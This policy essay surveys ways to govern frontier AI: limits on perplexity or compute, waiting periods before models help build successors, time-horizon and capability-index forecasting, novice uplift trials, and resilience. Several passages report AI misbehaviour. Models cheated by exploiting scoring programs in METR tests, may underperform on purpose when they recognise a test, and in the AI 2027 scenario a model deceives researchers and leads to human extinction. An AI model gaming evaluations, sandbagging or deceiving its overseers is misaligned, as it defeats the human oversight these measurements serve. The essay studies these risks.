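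A cap on computation becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. A limit on perplexity also accounts for better algorithms, because perplexity falls whether a company uses more chips or better methods. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

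Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most damaging objection to a perplexity limit is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives Kaplan's figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal scores for overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would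 therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

OpenAI's own graph supports the point. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems, but a perplexity gate would barely have detected this progress. The scores have fallen quickly in 2026, so perplexity is more informative now than it would have been then, but it could become uninformative again.

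Kaplan also objects that companies could make the score worse while barely weakening the model. One simple way is to change how the text is split into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 1,000 before dividing by N. If one developer's software splits the passage into 1,600 tokens, its model scores 0.63. If the other's splits it into 1,300, its model scores 0.77. With a limit at 0.7, only the first company would have to stop. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Scoring per character would remove this distortion, but a company could still choose training text that resembles the test passages less.

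Finally, a limit on pre-training alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites another concern from Kaplan's post, that labs held at a limit could use the wait to find better ways to train and then jump ahead once they were allowed to proceed.

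The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research. The last of these may be the most relevant and the hardest to measure. Although METR had unusually good access, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain.

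The fourth option from Lifland and colleagues would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a ceiling, for example less than 1% existential risk a month. Lifland and colleagues think this could be the ideal system if governments ran it well, because the other limits are rough substitutes for risk. A risk limit would reward a company for switching to an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, and it would allow faster progress where the evidence for safety was strong.

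The example ceiling of 1% a month is surprisingly permissive. A company that stayed at it would create a risk of about 11% over a year and 45% over five years, and several companies at the ceiling would create more. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction enough to justify a halt. A lower ceiling would answer that objection, but there is no record of past extinctions to check an estimate of 1% or 0.1% against. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that because the estimates are subjective, this option is more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government than the others are.

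### Speed limits on AI that builds AI

Speed limits target recursive self-improvement directly. The remaining AI Futures option would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, that would mean models from March or earlier, which predate the acceleration Amodei noticed in the summer. Companies could still sell their newest models. The rule would also give people more time to examine a model before it could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor's goals. Lifland and colleagues recommend either this rule or the compute shares, but not both.

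*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a model much stronger than its predecessor to help build the next one. This speed limit, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, is one of five elements in the legislation that the November essay outlines. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and broader pacing of the frontier.

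If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows at most six. The real number would be lower because training also takes time. Either wait would have little effect on a company that produces one much stronger model a year, but it would matter a great deal if AI research became so automated that generations would otherwise follow one another within weeks. The nine-month rule is much stricter, allowing at most four generations in three years.

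Both rules would be hard to enforce. A company might keep retraining an old model and argue that its original completion date still counts. Under the 60-to-90-day rule, it could release a series of small improvements, none of them "much stronger" than the last. Auditors would also need to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, although the same engineers may do both on the same day.

### Who would set the pace

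Amodei's first answer to the enforcement problem is embedded evaluators, outside staff with the access of an ordinary employee. The September essay committed Anthropic to having them and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has also begun to publish relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it allocates compute. An input limit or a speed limit would require similar figures from every company.

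In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the banking comparison. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Karpf argues more broadly that the AI industry cannot restrain itself, whatever its leaders believe, because their moral concerns conflict with their financial interests. Karpf notes that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

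METR's assessment gives Karpf some support. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded but cannot check most of the reasons. That arrangement might be enough for a regulator who could see the full report, but it gives the public much less.

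The November proposal answers part of the criticism by calling for legislation, including government power to block risky training, but this draws the opposite complaint. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Rules that require auditors and risk assessments cost large companies proportionately less than small ones, and a mandatory wait between generations could preserve companies' current rankings. It is reasonable to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down together, and Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

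But some details fit poorly with the charge that AI companies seek regulation to protect themselves. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that federal law should mainly set a floor that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would usually want the opposite on both points. The effect on competitors also depends on how the rule works. A ceiling on capability holds back the leader while others catch up, whereas a fixed wait for everyone doesn't. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as a rule that applies only above a stated capability, which would leave most small companies alone. The charge is therefore stronger against some designs than others, and it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

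Mowshowitz has a different complaint, about Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which the company competes at the frontier and its good practices spread to rivals. Competing there also pushes rivals to build stronger models faster. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to follow rather than lead, and considers the company's safety practices inadequate, which strengthens the case.

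### Whether the delay would be long enough

Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough to achieve this. Lifland disagrees because he expects the work to take many years, even with AI's help, and so thinks it would probably require a deal with China.

Amodei's goal is to gain an extra year or two. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed progress by its full length, gaining one year would take four to six waits. Two waits before AI reached a critical level would gain only four to six months, and possibly less, because older models could keep working on the next generation during each wait. The speed limit is one of five elements, and the others might add more time, but it cannot provide the extra year alone unless many generations still separate current models from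 the dangerous ones.

Amodei could reply that months matter more than they used to, since researchers now have capable models to study and AI to help study them. Domestic pacing may also gain more time than the American lead suggests. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. They still recommend moving to international pacing as early as possible.

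## The case for forecasting and preparing

Slowing AI development gains time, but someone still has to decide how to use it. Forecasts are meant to inform that decision early, because useful preparation, such as negotiating a treaty or upgrading a power grid, often takes years. A government that waits for a model to show a dangerous ability may still be preparing when that ability spreads.

Money and skilled people are limited too. Suppose that this year a government can afford either to harden its power grid or to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. If it has no idea whether AI will help hackers or bioweapon makers first, it can only guess or split the money. Forecasts also help people who want restraint. The low compute cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban many harmless training runs along with any dangerous ones. With better forecasts, regulators could ban fewer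 harmless runs.

This argument requires a forecast good enough to change what people do first, and somebody to act on it. The forecast doesn't have to give an exact date.

### The length of task an AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

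Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the short ones, picking out a particular type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds, while others take eight hours or more. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the successful times. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve giving the probability p of completing a task that takes a person time t:

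p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then complete 80% of tasks that take 2.4 hours and about 9% of tasks that take a working month (167 hours).

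The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

To extrapolate, one needs a starting point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. At 131 days each, that is 498 days, which leads to June 2027. Other starting points and growth rates give these dates for a one-month horizon:

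| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | Every 131 days (since 2023) | Every 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | October 2028 | November 2027 | April 2027 |
| 12 hours | February 2028 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| 66 hours | October 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026 |

METR has since added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, close to the middle column. The growth rate is better established than the starting point. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

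The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects the history of the trend more than the extrapolation above, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

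The human completion times also come from people new to the work. When METR timed contractors on its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour task would take someone familiar with the work between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

The measure is meant to help developers and governments decide how soon they need safeguards for AI that can carry out long projects alone. Kwa and colleagues focused on a horizon of one month partly because they couldn't rule out that a system with that horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm. Policymakers have noticed the measure. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. But it is difficult to name a decision that a time horizon changed by itself. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before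 its release in August 2025 and found a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That was so far below a month that it gave OpenAI little reason to hold the model back.

### Combined indices

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, stops being useful when the best models answer nearly all of it correctly. Epoch AI says this usually happens within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale, so people can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

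The method comes from school examinations, where students sit papers of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the model behind the index, in which the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer estimates these values together from the published results. If two models have scores on one benchmark, and the stronger of them and a third model have scores on a harder one, the overlaps put all three models on the same scale.

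One version of GPT-5 nano has an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of about 139 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. A version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 19% on FrontierMath and 78% on an easier math test. A three-point gap in ECI can therefore correspond to a large difference on one benchmark and almost none on another that is easy for both models. A single score also hides uneven abilities, such as those of a model that is unusually good at programming and mediocre at everything else.

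The index is meant to show whether progress is speeding up, particularly now that AI has begun to do AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic will treat the threshold as met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own research plausibly explains the increase. METR estimated the current rate using Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and evidence that Anthropic redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the result as roughly double, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3.

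Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is the clearest case of such measurements affecting what a developer does, but a disclosure to investors doesn't slow a training run. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, though the interval leaves room for doubt, because a speedup of 1.3 would be well short of it. Outsiders can't check the estimate against the public ECI, because Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

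### Capability evaluations and trials with novices

Time horizons and indices describe general ability. A capability evaluation is usually narrower, and helps a developer decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff evaluate a model. They first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Next, in a stage called elicitation, they adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks until the model stops failing for trivial reasons. They then give it the real test, with six attempts at each task. Afterwards, software and human reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring program, and correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks, a long delay when developers release models every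 couple of months.

Governments have acted on tests of this kind. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organizations to reassess their resilience.

For biological weapons, a developer also needs to know how much a model helps someone without training. Researchers recruit novices, randomly give some access to a model, and compare how the groups perform. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Researchers call the improvement the model provides over other resources, such as the internet, "uplift".

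The tasks participants do greatly affect what a trial can show. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a computer-based trial in which 10 people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months and 47 people with a scientific background did longer coding tasks. Such a trial can show whether a model supplies knowledge, but not whether a novice could keep cells alive in a dish.

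*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomized trial in a physical laboratory. Novices attempted tasks modeled on reverse genetics, the technique of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to AI models did not make them more likely to complete the main series of tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model, perhaps because text cannot teach everything people learn from watching someone handle cells.

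But few people in either group finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If 75 people worked with a model and 75 without, and 8 succeeded with it compared to 4 without, the difference would be too small to distinguish from luck. The models also dated from mid-2025, and the participants might have done better with more training in using them.

Anthropic had to decide on weaker evidence than this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards meant to keep it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its evaluations, which included a trial with novices, had not shown that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic could no longer rule out that it was. The trial scored written plans for acquiring a weapon, which are much easier for a language model to improve than laboratory technique. The safeguards were still a reasonable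 precaution, because their burden was small compared with the harm they might prevent and Anthropic could relax them later.

### Scenarios

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, tried to show how one event might lead to another, which none of these measurements does. The group, which later wrote Plan A, described what it expected in the next few months, asked what would follow, and continued until it reached an ending. It also used trend extrapolations and war games in which people played governments and companies.

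The story follows a fictional American company that uses each AI model to help build the next. By early 2026 its models make algorithmic progress 50% faster, and in March 2027 a model that outperforms the best human programmers makes it four times faster. China steals the weights of one model, which makes the American government less willing to slow down. When researchers find signs that a later model is deceiving them, a small committee must choose between continuing and switching to a safer design. The story has an ending for each choice, and continuing leads to human extinction.

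A reader who disagrees with one step in a scenario can trace what else would change. If the theft fails, the committee faces less pressure from China. A scenario can therefore help people decide where to intervene. In this case, they could secure model weights before AI starts to automate research.

Cotra's post on acceleration offers a way to check one of these links, the claim that AI can greatly speed up its own development. Progress comes from more computation as well as better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computation for experiments. If these matter equally and the computation stays fixed, the speed of research grows with the square root of labor, so going two to three times faster requires four to nine times the labor. Ideas also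 get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that it would take about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, which is surprisingly close, but Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to come true as written. Five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only a 33% chance of all happening. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one plausible path, and planners can learn from a scenario that never happens. But readers tend to remember the story and the year in the title better than the uncertainty. Its effect on policy is also hard to trace. JD Vance, the American vice president, said in May 2025 that he had read it, but that doesn't show that it changed any decisions.

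### What the methods can miss

A test shows what a model did with a particular setup, and someone using a different setup may get more out of the model. When METR moved its tests to different software, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the same tasks, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Evaluators can still treat a result as a minimum, because a successful attack proves that the model can carry it out, while a failed one is much weaker evidence that it can't. Developers should therefore add safeguards well before a model reaches the level of capability they fear, though nobody knows how large the margin should be.

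Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. If a model deliberately did badly, forecasts would be too reassuring, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a partial solution. Another AI reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out during its tests, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The AI reviewer also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead. These checks depend on honest answers from OpenAI and on models continuing to write out reasoning that people can follow. METR expected that extending this approach to stronger models would take considerable work.

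Saturation is the most pressing practical problem for time horizons. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but calibrating them takes a lot of human work. The original study used about 2,500 hours of it for more than 800 attempts, and timing three people on each of five month-long tasks would take about as long. METR added longer tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

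Long tasks that a program can score also differ from much real work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies train heavily on cybersecurity and machine learning problems, which make up many of METR's longer tasks, so horizons could grow without similar improvement elsewhere. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

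*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's time-horizon measure with data from inside OpenAI. At 80% success, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real research work, which works out to about 12 minutes. This gap is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. It is less reassuring about hacking, because breaking into a computer is a task with a clear result, much like METR's test tasks.

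A forecast is more useful when it names a specific ability and planners compare its date with the time a response takes. Even if accurate, "a one-month horizon by June 2027" might support a pause, a program of grid repairs or nothing at all. If repairing a grid takes three years, the work would finish after every date in the table above, so the operator should start now rather than wait for a better estimate. But if a company can switch on a safeguard in three months, the differences between the dates matter a great deal, and it makes sense to keep measuring.

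## The case for adapting to AI as it arrives

People who favor adapting expect that somebody will eventually get hold of each dangerous AI ability, whether from a stolen model, an open-weight model or a developer in a country without AI rules. The damage will then depend largely on how well everyone else has prepared. A grid operator who starts repairs now, because the work would take longer than any forecast covers, is already adapting.

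Bernardi and colleagues doubt that controls on the AI itself can remove the need to adapt. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a small team with access to the weights can often undo that training cheaply, and some developers release models without such safeguards. Safeguards that work can also block useful requests. A model that won't discuss virology may slow down a terrorist, but also a student or somebody looking for a treatment.

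### Where a harm can be interrupted

The framework follows a harm through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Steering acts before development and diffusion. Of the three adaptive measures already applied to the power grid, avoidance acts before use, defense before initial harm, and remedy before impact.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the chain with spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to particular people) against employees of an arms manufacturer.

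| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing personal emails | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gains access to it | Keep the model on the company's servers and cut off customers who misuse it |
| Use | The criminal sends emails to the manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details hard to find |
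| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal reaches confidential files | Defense: train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy: keep misleading documents among the real ones, and discourage staff with practical know-how from working for that state |

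A remedy takes effect late in the chain but often has to be ready early. False documents, for example, must be planted before the theft. Remedies also vary in how much harm they can repair. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* considers a version of the theft in which the criminal only wants money, so insurance can pay back some or all of the loss. If a foreign state steals a weapon design, insurance can't take away what the state has learned.

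Several layers of defense help because one is rarely enough. Suppose a criminal emails 50 employees and each has an independent 10% chance of being fooled. The chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. Training that cuts each person's chance to 2% still leaves the criminal a 64% chance of getting in, and AI makes it easier to write to more people. An approval rule for sensitive files still helps after someone has fallen for an email, so it may be worth more than the training.

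Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses, and putting them into practice while checking that they work. Societies often fail to put responses into practice. For example, they took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Road safety is a more hopeful precedent, although progress there also came decades after cars had become common. AI Resilience notes that deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to measures such as seat belts and campaigns against drunk driving.

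The framework fits misuse better than loss of control. To deal with institutions handing more and more decisions to AI, Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human approval for some decisions, and letting government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. Their list of defenses also includes research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish even when people can't supervise them. But that research changes the AI, so it belongs with steering. Its inclusion suggests that adaptation alone can offer little when people need protection from the AI itself.

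### Spending the adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner responds to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. The plan involves tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner shares their fear of catastrophic misuse but thinks denying terrorists access indefinitely is the wrong goal.

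The cost of building the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner says that something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Regulators who target whichever models are strongest at the time can therefore watch the few organizations able to build them. If they instead target a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, they have more people to watch every year.

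Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar problem, because its limit on unmonitored chips would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

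Toner would instead treat the delay as an adaptation buffer, the time from when people foresee a dangerous capability to when it becomes widely available. Suppose a frontier model first shows a certain hacking skill in January 2028 and open-weight models match it in January 2029. A government that learns of the skill when the frontier model appears has 12 months to prepare. If developers hold back the open-weight versions for another six months, it has 18 months. If forecasters also give a clear warning a year before the frontier model appears, it has 30. Toner supports both measures, using steering and predicting to gain time for adapting.

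For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching infrastructure operators what to expect, planning for recovery, and building the newest models into defensive software before attackers get similar ones. Toner's suggestions for biosecurity include screening orders of synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Some people argue that the strongest models will protect everyone against weaker ones. Toner expects this to work in some cases, but a model that finds a flaw in a water company's software is little help until the company installs the fix.

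Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, citing a statement by OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them. The laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive, but it found no such help from mid-2025 models, so Toner may have dated the start of the buffer too early. Such a mistake matters little for measures such as disease monitoring, which are useful anyway, but it matters more for measures that only make sense against AI.

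Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. Several threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no time to adapt.

The argument also doesn't cover AI takeover. People have a lot of experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves, and Toner is "much less sanguine" about adapting in that case. The essay therefore doesn't answer Scher and colleagues, whose main fear is takeover. It does raise a difficulty for them, because building a dangerous superintelligence would presumably get cheaper too.

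### What extraordinary measures cost

Toner objects that permanent denial would be both ineffective and damaging to freedom. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan develop the second objection. They are replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" regulation that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Thompson doesn't define the term precisely, so they offer three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it:

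- restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, rather than harm that has occurred, particularly when a less restrictive alternative exists;
- limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse;
- bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention doesn't have to meet all three criteria to count, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. An executive order blocking the release of a model that might help hackers would meet all three. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait is precautionary, but it would go through Congress. The criterion about responsibility is a much weaker objection to a rule meant to prevent loss of control, because the company that builds an uncontrollable system is directly responsible for it.

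Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading. Limiting their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar physical bottleneck in AI, so they expect any restrictions on access to weaken over time and governments to respond with stricter controls. These might begin with licenses for new models and extend to bans on open-weight models or limits on where researchers can travel. Since AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, governments' new powers might become permanent.

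The United States tried this in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, on the grounds that encryption would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled those restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

The claim about bottlenecks is too broad, because the supply of advanced chips is concentrated, and Scher and colleagues build their treaty on that fact. Much of the disagreement is explained by Toner's distinction between training a frontier model, which requires chips that are hard to get, and copying an ability that already exists, which restricting chips does little to prevent.

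Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms began spreading through the internet, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, installed patches more reliably and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools that anyone could download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, yet they came to be used mainly for defense. To guard against biological attacks, governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, measures that help whether or not the attacker used AI.

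This history is encouraging but only loosely comparable to the present. The older tools found flaws, while the strongest models can now carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, but a hospital may need months to change its systems.

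Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience lacks investment because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, which the American government is bad at organizing. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, and it feels fair because those companies create the risk. That feeling has some basis, since hospitals, utilities and taxpayers pay for resilience unless a law shifts the cost to AI companies. If the government can't organize the work, the advantages of resilience over denial remain theoretical. Kapoor and Narayanan think that neglecting resilience now will force governments into harsher and less effective measures later.

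### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Governments that care more about beating rivals than about safety also have a reason to invest in resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson argues that a country could develop advanced AI first and still gain less from it than a more resilient competitor. The American and Chinese AI strategies both include work on reducing risk, but neither presents a general ability to manage risk as a source of national advantage.

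Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that a failure in one quickly affects others, nobody has time to work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that such systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, because companies are connecting them to systems that are already complex, and the agents act quickly and sometimes unpredictably.

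What counts over time is then the benefit of AI minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson compares a country that gets advanced AI first with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower. The invented figures below show when the runner-up overtakes, if both countries gain 100 units a year and the leader has a two-year head start:

| Leader's yearly cost | Leader's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | Runner-up overtakes |
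|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 years after the leader's start |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.4 years after |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | 2.8 years after |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead when it begins |

Small differences in resilience matter little unless the costs of AI come close to its benefits, in which case they matter a great deal. Jackson treats both cases as possible and doesn't estimate which is more likely. The comparison also assumes that costs stay constant, but a leader that noticed it was losing ground could copy the runner-up's precautions.

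The practical advice doesn't depend on the race. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, restrict which systems it can enter, and keep a switch that stops it. Infrastructure operators can preserve manual controls. Data centers can develop ways to shut down one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off other customers, and local officials can find out in advance whether they have the authority to order a shutdown. Most of these measures work even if nobody knows whether a criminal, a foreign government or a faulty agent caused the problem. But a supplier's carelessness can still harm a company that takes precautions, which gives companies less reason to pay for them. Jackson thinks companies may have to coordinate or governments may have to lead.

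Jackson focuses on futures between abundance and catastrophe and says explicitly that this is no argument against prevention.

### What developers must report

Adapting after an accident requires knowing what went wrong, and the developer often knows first. California, New York and the European Union have therefore passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

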